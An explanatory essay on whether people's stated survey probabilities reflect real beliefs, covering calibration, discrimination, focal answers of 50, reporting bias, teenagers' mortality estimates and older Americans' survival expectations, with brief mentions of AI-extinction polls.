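# Do ordinary people's stated probabilities predict outcomes and behavior, and does that carry over to AI extinction?

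## What a stated probability is and how its validity is judged

A stated probability is the number a person gives in a survey when asked how likely an event is. The usual format is the percent-chance question, which people answer with a number from 0 to 100. Since about 1990, economists have asked ordinary people such questions about their own lives, such as whether they will lose their job this year, have their home burgled, or live to 75. They have also asked about events that affect everyone at once, such as a rise in prices. Pollsters now also ask for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The public mostly sees the answers to such questions as a single average, such as a 15 percent chance.

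On the belief view, people who answer 15 have some idea of how likely the event is and report it with error. Respondents round, misjudge, and in some cases mishear the question, but a person who says 15 does think the event less likely than a person who says 60.

On the expressive view, a stated probability mainly expresses an attitude, such as worry, disapproval or party loyalty. There is a decent case for this view, since survey respondents have nothing at stake in their answers, many people seldom use percentages, and a question about something dreadful can prompt people to report how dreadful it would be rather than how likely it is. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, recounts a similar conjecture by the finance economist John Cochrane that people asked about investments give painful outcomes more weight than their real likelihood warrants.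 Manski knew of no study that had tested it.

Both views can be partly right. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent may say 20 because they are frightened, and the dispute is then about how much of the stated 20 percent comes from fear.

In a third case, people sincerely hold a belief but do nothing about it, which from the outside looks like the expressive case. A resident of an earthquake zone may honestly put the chance of a serious earthquake in the next ten years at 30 percent and still not have bolted the bookcase to the wall, perhaps because bolts are a nuisance, or the resident rents, or never made a plan to do it. Manski points out that people's ability to report percent chances does not imply that they think in probabilities or use them to make decisions in daily life. Inaction alone is therefore poor evidence that a stated probability was insincere.

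In an earlier review of the field, *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski conceded that researchers cannot formally refute the claim that people's answers hide what they "truly hold", because thinking cannot be observed. Researchers can, however, compare the answers with what happens afterwards.

### Ten workers and two sets of answers

Suppose ten people work in a warehouse, six on permanent contracts and four on temporary ones. In January a researcher asks each of them the percent chance that they will lose their job within the year. By December two of them, both temporary workers, have lost their jobs. Here are two sets of answers the ten might have given (all the numbers are invented).

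| Worker | Contract | By December | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permanent | kept job | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | permanent | kept job | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | permanent | kept job | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | permanent | kept job | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | permanent | kept job | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | permanent | kept job | 30 | 40 |
| 7 | temporary | kept job | 10 | 50 |
| 8 | temporary | kept job | 20 | 50 |
| 9 | temporary | lost job | 30 | 90 |
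| 10 | temporary | lost job | 10 | 90 |
| Average, all ten | | | 20 | 50 |
| Average, kept job | | | 20 | 40 |
| Average, lost job | | | 20 | 90 |

Calibration is agreement between the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event happens. Set A is perfectly calibrated because the average answer is 20 percent and two of the ten workers lost their jobs. But the workers who lost their jobs and those who kept them both gave an average answer of 20 percent, so using the answers to guess who would lose their job would work no better than chance.

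Set B is badly calibrated because its average is 50 and the true rate is 20. It does have discrimination, which means that people who later experienced the event gave higher probabilities (90) than people who did not (40).

Set B is also easier to correct. Subtracting 30 points from every answer lowers the average to 20 and leaves the 50-point gap unchanged. No such adjustment would fix Set A. But if a poll reported only the average, Set A's would be accurate and Set B's would be 30 points too high.

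Stated probabilities have incremental validity if they still predict an outcome after the researcher has taken age, health, occupation and other recorded facts into account. Anyone who had read the personnel file in January could have guessed that the four temporary workers were more likely to lose their jobs. The answers in Set B add to that information, because among the temporary workers, the two who lost their jobs said 90 and the two who stayed said 50. If all four had said 70, the overall average would still be 50 and the two who lost their jobs would still have answered higher than the rest (70 against 45), but the researcher would have learned nothing beyond what the contracts already showed.

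Stated probabilities can also be checked against behavior, for example by testing whether workers who report a higher chance of losing their jobs are more likely to look for other work or put off buying a car. If they are, the number is at least connected with something that matters to them. But behavior is hard to interpret, because people act on what they want as well as on what they expect. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four care only about their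 own money and offer half because they expect the other player to reject anything less.

Calibration on one question is weak evidence against the expressive view, since a mood can land near the right average by luck. Discrimination is stronger evidence, because general gloom unrelated to the warehouse cannot pick out workers 9 and 10. Worry prompted by something at the warehouse, such as the manager no longer making eye contact with them, can pick them out. But that worry carries information about the danger, so the number is usable as a report of it, though maybe an inflated one. Behavior is the most ambiguous of the four checks, because fear can both raise the number and drive the action, and because a sincere belief may lead to no action.

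Real answers can have the faults of Set B in an extreme form. In *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, the psychologists Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017) describe percent-chance questions that they and a group of economists wrote for a large American survey of 15- and 16-year-olds in 1997. The teenagers' answers about events such as pregnancy and arrest predicted what they later reported, with correlations between .27 and .64. For some events, such as finishing high school by age 20, the average answer was also close to the actual rate. But the teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at 18 percent on average, when the real figure was below 0.1 percent. Part of the excess came from respondents who said 50 and seem to have meant that they did not know. The answers about dying still carried some information, because teenagers who gave higher chances also reported more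 concern about their safety and more risky behavior, both then and in young adulthood. Critics of percent-chance questions cited the mortality answers so often that the survey dropped the whole set for several rounds, then brought it back without the questions about dying.

Manski considers whether the teenagers' answers conveyed how terrible it would be to die rather than what they believed, and he leaves the question open. He is equally unsure about burglary. In a 1994 national survey, men put the chance of a burglary in the coming year at 16 percent and women at 17 percent, while about 5 percent of men and 3 percent of women reported one. A theory that fear inflates every estimate has to explain why the same respondents showed no such pessimism about losing their job or health insurance, which are also frightening.

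### Personal and shared events

All the checks in the warehouse depended on job loss happening to some workers and not to others. Job loss, burglary and death are personal events, whose outcomes differ from person to person. The inflation rate and human extinction are shared events, which have one outcome for everybody.

Respondents often have private information about events in their own lives, meaning knowledge that the researcher's data do not contain. A worker, for example, may know about a quarrel with a supervisor. Incremental validity, the predictive power that stated probabilities add to the recorded facts, in effect measures this private information. The teenagers' stated chance of being in school a year later predicted enrollment better than their absences or arrests did, though not as well as whether they were already enrolled. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff suggest that the answers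 summed up knowledge about the teenagers' lives that the reports of behavior had missed.

Most of this is no longer possible if a researcher instead asks the ten workers whether the country will be in recession by December. They will all get the same outcome, so the researcher cannot test discrimination by comparing people who experienced the event with people who did not. Calibration is also harder to judge. If the average answer is 30 percent and no recession comes, that one outcome doesn't show whether 30 was too high. The researcher would need a long run of comparable questions to check whether a recession followed about three times in ten when people said 30.

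Researchers often cannot find the same respondents again, so they compare the average answer in one year's survey with the share of a fresh sample who report the event a year later. The burglary figures come from this method. It can test calibration but not discrimination, because it does not link anyone's answer to that person's own outcome. Manski notes that the comparison also assumes outcomes are independent from one respondent to the next. That is roughly true of burglaries but not of a recession, where a bigger sample does not help because a thousand people's answers about the same recession still provide only one test case.

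People also have little private information about such events, since few know anything about next year's economy that is not in the news. Economists' standard assumption is rational expectations, which means that people hold the correct probabilities given the information they have. Everybody should then give nearly the same number, but answers vary enormously. Perhaps people interpret the same news differently, which would fit the belief view. But when neither private information nor separate outcomes constrain the answers, attitude can affect them more.

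*How Should We Measure Consumer Confidence (Sentiment)?* (Dominitz and Manski, 2003) tracks answers to verbal questions in the Michigan Survey of Consumers, a monthly American survey behind a well-known index of consumer sentiment, from June 2002 to May 2003. Each question's score is the percentage of favorable answers minus the percentage of unfavorable ones, plus 100. The score for respondents' own family finances stayed between 125 and 137 all year, while the score for whether the country would have good or bad times financially rose from 65.5 in March 2003 to 118.4 in May. Mood may explain some of that rise, but a second question about national business conditions, which asked for "better" or "worse" instead of "good" or "bad", moved much less, between 103 and 132. Dominitz and Manski suspect that vague wording caused much of the instability, although they allow that the national economy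 may be less steady than family finances, or that people may know less about it.

### Why economists stopped asking and started again

Verbal questions like this go back to the 1940s, when the US Federal Reserve Board began funding an annual survey of household finances by the University of Michigan. A typical question, quoted in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994), was "do you think you people will be making more money or less money" a year from now. Economists disagreed about whether the answers were useful, and the Board appointed a committee, which in 1955 reported doubts that they predicted individual households' later behavior. George Katona, who led the Michigan work, replied that the answers could still predict how consumers behaved in the aggregate.

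The committee and Katona could both have been right, because answers that are useless for telling one household from another may still rise and fall with total spending. The committee wanted researchers to interview the same people again, while Katona was content with the movement of averages, so to some extent they were asking for different kinds of validity.

The dispute continued at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, whose papers appeared as *The Quality and Economic Significance of Anticipations Data* (1960). Thomas Juster contributed a paper on spending intentions. His full-length study, *Anticipations and Purchases* (1964), was largely negative about the verbal questions, but it also resolved the difficulty by treating answers to them as statements about probability. A person who tells an interviewer "yes, we intend to buy a car"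 means that the chance is high enough that "yes" fits better than "no".

If that is so, a yes-or-no question loses most of the information. Manski later worked out how much, using an election poll. Suppose 60 percent of voters say they are more likely to vote for Gore than for Bush, and everyone votes for one of the two. "More likely" can mean any probability from 50 to 100 percent. If the voters who favor Gore each have a 50 percent chance of voting for him, and those who favor Bush are certain to vote for Bush, Gore gets 30 percent of the vote. If the voters who favor Gore are certain and those who favor Bush each have a 50 percent chance of voting for Gore, he gets 80 percent. The poll alone is consistent with any share between 30 and 80 percent.

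For cars the trouble lay with the people who said no. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, writes the share of households that buy as

x = pr + (1 − p)s

where p is the share who say they intend to buy, r is the share of those who do buy, and s is the share of buyers among everyone else. To put invented numbers in: if 10 percent intend to buy and 60 percent of them do, while 10 percent of the others also buy, the total is 6 + 9 = 15 percent, and most of the cars go to people who had no intention of buying one. Should s creep up from 10 to 12 percent, sales rise noticeably and the survey of intentions gives no sign of it. Juster found that real purchases had this shape. He also suspected that some answers about intentions reflected what people would like to do, which is the expressive view in miniature.

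In July 1964 the Census Bureau tried asking people for the probability that they would buy something. Its interviewers went back to about 800 households that had just answered its regular survey of buying intentions and gave them a card with eleven steps, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" up to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". They returned in January 1965 to find out what the households had bought. The 10 percent of the original sample who had said "don't know" about their intentions all gave a probability.

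The stated probabilities discriminated well. Juster reports that they explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases between households as stated intentions did, chiefly because they sorted the large group of people with no plans into likelier and less likely buyers. They also had incremental validity: once the probabilities were in the equation, the intentions behaved "like random numbers". They were less well calibrated. The average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12 percent, but 17 percent bought one, even though strikes in the car industry should have held purchases down. In an earlier pilot with 192 households near Detroit, the average stated chance was 17 percent and 22 percent bought. Wishful thinking would be expected to make the stated probabilities too high, rather than too low as they were in both surveys.

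For household appliances, it was uncertain even whether the average answer was too high or too low. So many people had chosen the bottom step of the card that the result depended on what probability that step was taken to mean. Counting it as a 2.5 percent chance probably made the average too high, and counting it as zero made it too low. The same problem will arise with any rare event.

Households' attitudes, expectations and finances were much more closely related to their stated probabilities than to their actual purchases. A defender of the expressive view could argue that optimism may have raised some of the stated probabilities without leading to purchases. A more ordinary explanation is that events between July and January that no household could have foreseen weakened the relationship between purchases and anything measured beforehand. Car buying is also close to the most favorable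 case for stated probabilities, because respondents were forecasting their own behavior, about which they had more private information than anyone else.

Market researchers adopted Juster's method, but economists ignored it for a quarter of a century. When his article came out, they were already teaching that one should believe what people do, not what they say. They inferred expectations from choices, usually by assuming that the expectations were correct. Manski looked for the scientific basis of this hostility and found it "meager". It consisted of some criticism in 1946 of interviews with businessmen and the disappointing record of the verbal questions, which had led economists to conclude that all data on expectations were suspect.

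A more principled objection was that survey respondents have no incentive to be honest. In a laboratory, an experimenter can create one with a scoring rule, for example by taking away money in proportion to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 0.3 then expects to lose 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by saying 0.3, compared with 0.25 by saying 0.5 and 0.30 by saying 0. Honesty is therefore the best choice, at least for a person who cares only about the average loss. But the experimenter has to find out whether the event occurred, which is often impossible in a survey. Dominitz and Manski replied that respondents have no incentive to be honest about their past income either, yet economists routinely use those answers.

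The refusal ended in the early 1990s. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, began asking respondents in 1992 for their percent chance of living to 75, and Jeff Dominitz and Manski started the Survey of Economic Expectations in 1993. Skeptics told Manski that people would not answer such questions or would answer only 0, 50 or 100. In the 1993 survey, 70 percent of the 622 respondents gave usable percent chances for their household's income over the coming year, more than the 63 percent who would report its income for the past year.

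## Asking for a percent chance and reading the answers

When interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study asked older Americans for their chance of living to a certain age, 43 percent answered 0, 50 or 100, according to *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021). Skeptics who expected people to give only those three answers were therefore partly right. Economists call these focal answers, because people who give them may not mean those exact probabilities. Someone who says 50 may mean an even chance, somewhere in the middle, or that they have no idea, but all of these count as 50 when researchers average the answers.

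### Putting the question

Most surveys start by explaining the scale. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study say that 0 means absolutely no chance and 100 means absolutely sure, then give rain as an example. A person might say 10 percent if they think rain is very unlikely tomorrow, or 80 percent if they think there is a very good chance of it.

Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff helped write a longer introduction for the 1997 survey of teenagers. They drafted it by listening to teenagers think aloud as they answered, then rewriting whatever confused the teenagers. It offers 3 or 15 percent as examples for something possible but unlikely, 46 or 52 for a pretty even chance, and 78 or 94 for something likely but not certain. The teenagers then practiced on the chance of getting the flu and the chance of eating pizza in the next year. The example numbers were meant to encourage answers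 that weren't round, but respondents rarely gave such answers except near 0 and 100.

Examples help people learn the scale, but they may also influence their answers. The smallest nonzero example is 3 percent in the introduction for teenagers and 10 percent in the one about rain. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000, a respondent who copies the 3 percent gives an answer 30 times too high.

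After the introduction, respondents either name a number or mark a point on a scale, and the format can change their answers. Several surveys in the 1990s asked open questions about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and researchers noticed that answers clustered at 50. The cluster disappeared when Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, offered a scale with explicit response options instead. They concluded that an open question leads some people to say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and the interviewer writes down 50. One teenager in the think-aloud interviews, asked about the chance of getting HIV from sex, reasoned "It could; it could not" and settled on fifty-fifty.

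People who answered on the scale presumably knew no more about breast cancer than the others did. Their uninformed answers were still in the data, but they no longer clustered at 50, where a researcher could see them.

Another way to get fewer 50s is to ask what percentage of people will experience something, instead of asking for the chance that one person will. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2000) reports this result from a large sample of adolescents and adults. Comerford recommends more research on a similar question about survival, which asks "how many out of 100 respondents just like you" will reach a given age. But such questions make sense only for events that happen to people individually, so they can't be used to ask about a recession or human extinction.

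The directors of the teenagers' survey at first insisted on asking for answers in words, because they thought young people could not handle percentages. Manski objected that answers like "very likely" could not be compared with actual rates. Such phrases are also ambiguous. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff cite the finding that a "likely" snowfall may imply a higher probability in December than in October, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note that two people can have very different numbers in mind for the same phrase. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,202 people that tested how well their understanding of a stated chance matched an official scheme that assigns numbers to phrases. People did better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. However, the experiment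 tested how people read probabilities, not how they produce them, as surveys ask them to do.

Some researchers have found that verbal answers predict behavior and outcomes as well as numbers do. So words may be good enough for measuring discrimination, which requires only a ranking of respondents. They can't be used to measure calibration, because "unlikely" doesn't give a specific probability to compare with how often the event happened.

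Interviewers can also keep the open question and ask a follow-up of anyone who answers 50. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study have done this for the chance of living to 75. They ask whether living to 75 and dying before then are about equally likely, or whether the respondent is just unsure about the chances. In the economist Michael Hurd's 2009 account, which Comerford summarizes, 23 percent of the sample answered 50, and 63 percent of those people did not choose "equally likely" in the follow-up. They made up about 14 percent of everybody interviewed. This happened even more often when the question was whether the stock market would rise.

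Comerford infers that these people believed the chance was some other number and reported one too close to 50. This inference goes a little too far, because a person who is unsure of the chances may have no other number to report. The follow-up does show that most of the 50s did not reflect a considered judgment that the chance was one half, but it does not give researchers a number to record instead.

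In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked all 1,020 respondents a similar question, whatever number they had given. Respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then indicated whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. Those who said 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know.

### Rounding, and what to do about the 50s

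An answer of 50 can be a real estimate, even though some people use it to mean "no idea". Someone who rounds to the nearest 10 and says 50 believes the chance is between 45 and 55. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 and says 50 could believe anything from 25 to 75, and if they say 0, they could believe anything up to 25. A researcher can get some idea of how coarsely a person rounds from their other answers. A respondent who says 35 to one question and 80 to another probably did not choose between only 0, 50 and 100 on the next.

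The 50s matter more when the event is rarer. Suppose 100 people answer a question about something unlikely (the numbers are invented). Seventy give answers that average 10 and thirty say 50, so the average is 22. If twenty of the thirty said 50 only because they had no idea, and would otherwise have answered like the seventy, the average should have been 14. A researcher who throws out all thirty gets 10. A newspaper reader who sees only the average cannot tell which of these figures is closest to what people believe.

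The simplest remedy is to drop suspect answers, but it is hard to decide which ones to drop. Comerford gives an example from research on survival. One economist dropped people who gave themselves no chance of living another decade and kept those who were certain they would, while two others did the reverse. Both choices exclude some people who meant what they said, and those people may well have the most private information, such as a terminal diagnosis.

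Answers of 0 and 100 can be quite accurate. *An interpretation of focal point responses as nonadditive beliefs* examines people's expectations of working full time after age 62. It reports that people who gave the same focal answer every time they were asked were quite accurate, while those who moved to a focal answer only as they approached 62 were too extreme. Dropping every 0 and 100 would therefore discard accurate answers along with the overly extreme ones.

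A gentler remedy is to redistribute the extra 50s. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) estimated how many 50s a survey would have produced with a printed scale and spread the excess over other values. They checked two versions of this method on their own data, then applied it to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution. In the invented example, this step turns 22 into 14. It can correct an average, but it doesn't show which of the thirty people's answers should change, or to what, so it doesn't help predict what will happen to any one of them.

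Modelling how people answer is meant to keep every respondent in the analysis. In *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, Kleinjans and van Soest (2014) estimate an underlying probability together with people's tendencies to round, to give a focal 50 or to skip the question. They use data from the Health and Retirement Study, in which the same people answer again every few years and some repeatedly say 50. The results depend on the model and on the questions it covers. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four questions, rounding alone could explain almost all the 50s on three of them. In the published version, which covers six, focal 50s matter for some questions.

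Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, is much more critical of 50s. He estimates that at least 65 percent of those he studied conveyed no information. The two results need not conflict, because he studied answers about stock returns, which many people know far less about than their own health or plans. He also found that 50s made up at most 70 percent of the answers he could identify as uninformative, so a researcher who deals only with the 50s would leave at least 30 percent of those answers in the data.

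### Comerford's model of reporting bias

The usual assumption about errors of this kind is that they cancel out. In symbols,

report = belief + noise

where the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down. Comerford adds a term:

report = belief + reporting bias + noise

Unlike noise, the bias depends on the belief itself. If people dislike the ends of the scale, someone who believes the chance is 97 percent may say 90, and someone who believes it is 3 percent may say 10. Averaging thousands of answers removes the noise but not the bias. The bias also means that equal gaps between answers can represent unequal gaps between beliefs. In Comerford's example, two English respondents who say 45 and 40 percent hold more similar beliefs than two who say 6 and 1 percent.

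His evidence that people use the ends of the scale differently comes from a 2006 survey of 37,512 people over 50 in fourteen European countries and Israel. Interviewers asked for the chance of living another 11 to 15 years. In Ireland 24.8 percent answered 100, compared with 4.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Danes were about three times as likely as Belgians to answer 100, although life expectancy was a year lower in Denmark. The gap probably reflects how willing Danes and Belgians are to say 100 more than how long they expect to live.

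Such a bias can make groups appear to differ in their beliefs when they don't. Life tables give people's actual chances of survival by age and sex. In the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey of people aged 50 and over, women's answers fell 3.9 points further below the life tables than men's did. Researchers had concluded from such gaps that women are more pessimistic about survival. But a woman is more likely to reach 80 than a man of the same age, so a reluctance to give answers near 100 lowers her answer more. When Comerford compared women and men with the same life-table chances, the gap disappeared.

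Comerford explains the apparent optimism of older people in a similar way. Interviewers ask people aged 66 to 69 about living to 80 and people aged 70 to 74 about living to 85. Someone who says 50 at age 69 and again at 71 seems to have become more hopeful, but may say 50 every time. Of the 4,795 people who had moved up to an older target age, 185 gave the same answer in three successive interviews without reporting better health, not counting those who always said 0 or 100. Of these 185, 102 said 50, so here too the uninformative answers were not all 50s.

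If Comerford is right about the bias, correcting for it should make the answers better at predicting who dies. He tried to predict which of 12,466 people interviewed in 2010–11 would be dead by 2016–17. He measured the fit with a pseudo R-squared, which is 0 when the answers predict no better than giving everybody the same chance of dying, and rises as the predictions improve. It was 2.8 percent with the percentages taken at face value, and rose to 6.2 percent when he added each person's rank among those asked about the same target age.

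That more than doubles the fit, but it supports the model less than it appears to. Much of the gain probably comes from age. Comerford ranked people only against others with the same target age, so a person's rank and raw answer together partly indicate how old that person is. Once he included age, sex, race and home ownership, the ranks raised the fit only from 6.6 to 7.3 percent. The gain also does not look like a smooth stretching of the scale, because people ranked between the 91st and 95th percentiles were much less likely to have died than their raw answers implied, but this was not true of people ranked just above them.

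Comerford also tried adding a squared term, which raised the fit from 2.8 percent to a little over 3 percent. It added almost nothing once the model included age and the other controls. This is a poor test of his idea because a squared term makes the curve steeper at one end and flatter at the other, while his idea requires it to be steeper at both. He also counted everyone missing from the later interviews as dead, though some of them had presumably moved or dropped out of the survey.

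The prediction test gives the model only modest support, and the comparison of women and men is better evidence for it. A person can sincerely report a belief and still be several points off because of how they use a scale. This matters for the dispute between the belief view and the expressive view because it means a number can be misleading without fear or loyalty.

### Probabilities near zero

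An error of a few percentage points matters little when the true chance is 50 percent, but when the true chance is 0.1 percent, the error is many times larger than the chance itself. If people can answer only in whole numbers, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to choose between 0, which means impossible, and 1 percent, which is ten times too high.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people for the chance of catching H1N1 influenza (swine flu) and the chance of dying from it if they did. Respondents answered on a line from 0 to 100, and anyone who answered between 0 and 1 got a second question with finer options inside that range. Fewer people then said exactly 0, which means some of the original zeros had been small numbers rounded down. The revised answers also predicted people's attitudes and self-reported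 behavior better than the first answers.

The improvement suggests that people can make meaningful distinctions below 1 percent if a survey lets them. It is less clear that those distinctions were about probability. The researchers compared the answers with attitudes and reported behavior, not with who caught the flu, and fear of swine flu could also have shaped those attitudes and behavior. Only people who had answered 1 or less got the second question, so someone who said 5 because it sounded small never saw the finer options. The answer format also affects estimates of extinction risk, which are far lower when people answer in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answer in percentages.

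Rounding doesn't explain every answer of 0. Persoskie (2013), in *How well can adolescents really judge risk?*, compared what happened to the American teenagers of 1997 with the chances they had given a year earlier. Of the girls who became pregnant, 53 percent had put their chance of pregnancy at 0. Of the teenagers who were arrested, 30 percent had put their chance of arrest at 0, and of those no longer in school, 63 percent had put their chance of leaving at 0. Persoskie interprets these answers as a sense of invulnerability. Some of the teenagers may have meant 1 or 2 percent, but that would still have been a bad estimate for most of them.

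He also tested incremental validity, meaning whether the teenagers' stated probabilities improved on predictions made from their other survey answers. For each outcome he picked four other facts from the survey, such as whether a girl had ever had sex. If one picks at random a girl who became pregnant and a girl who did not, ranking them by stated probability puts the right girl higher 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the four facts raised this to 87 percent, and adding the stated probability gave no further improvement. Adding it raised the figure from 75 to 76 percent for arrest and from 71 to 73 percent for school enrollment. The teenagers knew something about their own futures, but most of it was already in their other answers.

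The teenagers' answers about dying stand out even more beside their average answers to other questions. *Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) compared those averages with the actual rates.

| Event | Average stated chance (%) | Actual rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma by age 20 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| In school a year later | 92.5 | 79.6 |
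| Working over 20 hours a week a year later, if in school | 57.7 | 27.2 |
| Pregnant within a year (girls) | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Getting someone pregnant within a year (boys) | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Arrested within a year | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| In jail or prison by age 20 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Dead within a year | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Dead by age 20 | 20.3 | 0.5 |

General pessimism does not explain the last two rows, because the same teenagers were too optimistic about school and jobs, and the girls put their chance of pregnancy at less than half the actual rate. The extra 50s do not explain all of the excess either. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report that the median (middle) answer about dying, which is much less sensitive to the extra 50s than the average is, was around 10 percent, or half the average. That is still about a hundred times the actual chance of dying within a year, so the answers would be far too high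 even without the extra 50s.

Much of the remaining overestimate may come from how people guess when they know little about a risk. They tend to guess toward the middle of the scale, and when the true chance is nearly 0, there is almost no room to guess too low. If ten people each have a 0.1 percent chance, and nine say 0 while one says 50, their answers average 5 percent. This should happen with any very rare event, good or bad. The table gives slight evidence of it, since teenagers also overestimated their chance of going to jail or prison, the next rarest event after dying, by about double. Asking about something rare and welcome, such as winning a large prize, would test this well. If people overestimate that as badly as death, dread is not needed to explain the answers about dying.

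The teenagers also paid little attention to the length of time in the question. Their average estimate of their chance of dying rose only from 18.7 to 20.3 percent when the period went from one year to about four. Among those who gave two different numbers, a third gave the higher one for the shorter period, which can't be right because anyone who dies within a year is also dead by 20. These answers look more like numbers made up on the spot than strongly held beliefs about dying at 16. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe a survey of 3,000 adults in Malawi who also put their chance of dying much higher than it was, although their answers about HIV were generally coherent and fitted their reported behavior.

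The American survey was too small to show whether the most pessimistic teenagers were more likely to die. With about 3,200 respondents and a death rate of 0.1 percent, only around three would have died within the year. Add Health, a much longer study, had enough deaths to compare. *Adolescents survival expectations and premature mortality* describes 18,923 American adolescents in that study who said in 1994–95 how likely they were to live to 35, choosing from phrases that ran from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Researchers followed them through 2021. After adjustment for sex and race, those who had put their chances at 50 percent or less were more likely to have died than those who were almost certain. Most teenagers who expect to die young do not, but some of the pessimists evidently had reason to be pessimistic.

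## Testing answers about one's own survival

Answers about survival can be tested sooner in people in their fifties and sixties than in teenagers, who die so rarely that testing their answers took decades. In 1992, interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study questioned 12,652 Americans, mainly people born between 1931 and 1941 and their spouses, and in 1994 went back to find out who was still alive.

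Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, used the answers of 11,090 people aged 46 to 65. They left out people whose relatives had completed the interview for them, because interviewers did not ask relatives to guess the respondent's expectations. In 1992, interviewers asked people the chances that "you will live to be 75 or more", on a scale from 0 (absolutely no chance) to 10 (absolutely certain), and then asked about living to 85. In 1994 they asked both questions again on a scale from 0 to 100. About 98 percent of people answered. An answer of 7 in 1992 appears below as 70 percent.

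### Average answers and life tables

For the people born between 1931 and 1941, the average answers in 1992 compare with the life table for 1990 as follows.

| | Living to 75: average answer (%) | Living to 75: life table (%) | Living to 85: average answer (%) | Living to 85: life table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66.3 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 43.8 |
| Men | 62.2 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 24.2 |
| All | 64.5 | 67.7 | 42.7 | 34.9 |

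Women underestimated their chance of living to 75 by eight points, while men overestimated theirs by three. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall average is only three points too low and makes people look better calibrated than they are. Hurd and McGarry suggest that people judge by the deaths of both men and women around them and don't adjust enough for their own sex. Men also overestimated their chance of living to 85 by almost 15 points.

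The life table is an imperfect standard. It combines the death rates at every age in a single year, so if death rates later fall, people live longer than the table implies. An earlier article, *Evaluation of the Subjective Probabilities of Survival in the Health and Retirement Study* (Hurd and McGarry, 1995), compared the answers of 55-year-olds with a projected table for the year 2000. The answers averaged 66 percent for living to 75 and 43 percent for living to 85, while the projected figures were 70 and 40. Compared with the single-year table, the projected table made people look less overoptimistic about living to 85 and slightly more pessimistic about living to 75.

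In their 1995 article, Hurd and McGarry also checked whether the answers behave like probabilities. Nobody can reach 85 without first reaching 75, so the answer for 85 should be lower. It was lower for about 70 percent of respondents, and most of the others gave the same answer twice. The problem was worst among people who were certain of reaching 75, 42 percent of whom were also certain of reaching 85. Some had probably rounded up from 90 or 95 percent, but Hurd and McGarry doubted that so many people could be that optimistic and suspected that some had misunderstood the questions.

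### How people revise their answers

If the answers report beliefs, people should change them when they get news about their prospects. Between 1992 and 1994, 39 percent of respondents lowered their answer about living to 75, 34 percent raised it and 27 percent gave the same one. The average fell by 1.4 points. It should have risen, because everyone interviewed in 1994 had survived two of the years in question. Hurd and McGarry attribute the fall to unexpected bad news, although they allow that the switch to a finer scale may also have lowered the average.

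People revised their answers in the right direction. Those whose rating of their own health dropped from good to poor lowered their stated chance of reaching 75 by 16 points on average, and those who went from fair to excellent raised it by 19. On its own this is weak evidence for the belief view, because someone in low spirits may rate everything worse. Revisions after a cancer diagnosis or a parent's death are better evidence, because those events don't depend on the respondent's mood. Hurd and McGarry estimated how much each such event changed the answers, holding the others constant.

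| Event between the interviews | Change in chance of living to 75 (points) | Change in chance of living to 85 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent developed cancer | −11.2* | −10.0* |
| Mother died before 75 | −12.1* | −20.0* |
| Mother died between 75 and 84 | −1.4 | −7.6* |
| Mother died at 85 or older | −3.1 | −7.2* |
| Father died before 75 | −12.5* | −9.4 |
| Husband or wife died | −8.6* | −2.1 |
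| Brother or sister died | −0.9 | +0.2 |

An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Some of them are based on few cases. About 115 people had a new cancer diagnosis. The sample shares in the article imply that only about 40 people lost a mother under 75 and fewer than 25 lost a father under 75.

When a mother died between 75 and 84, her children lowered their stated chance of living to 85 but hardly changed their stated chance of living to 75, an age she had reached. Grief could explain a drop after any death in the family, but it should lower both answers. The next row fits the belief view less well. A mother's death at 90 gives her children no reason to doubt that they will reach 85, yet they lowered that answer too.

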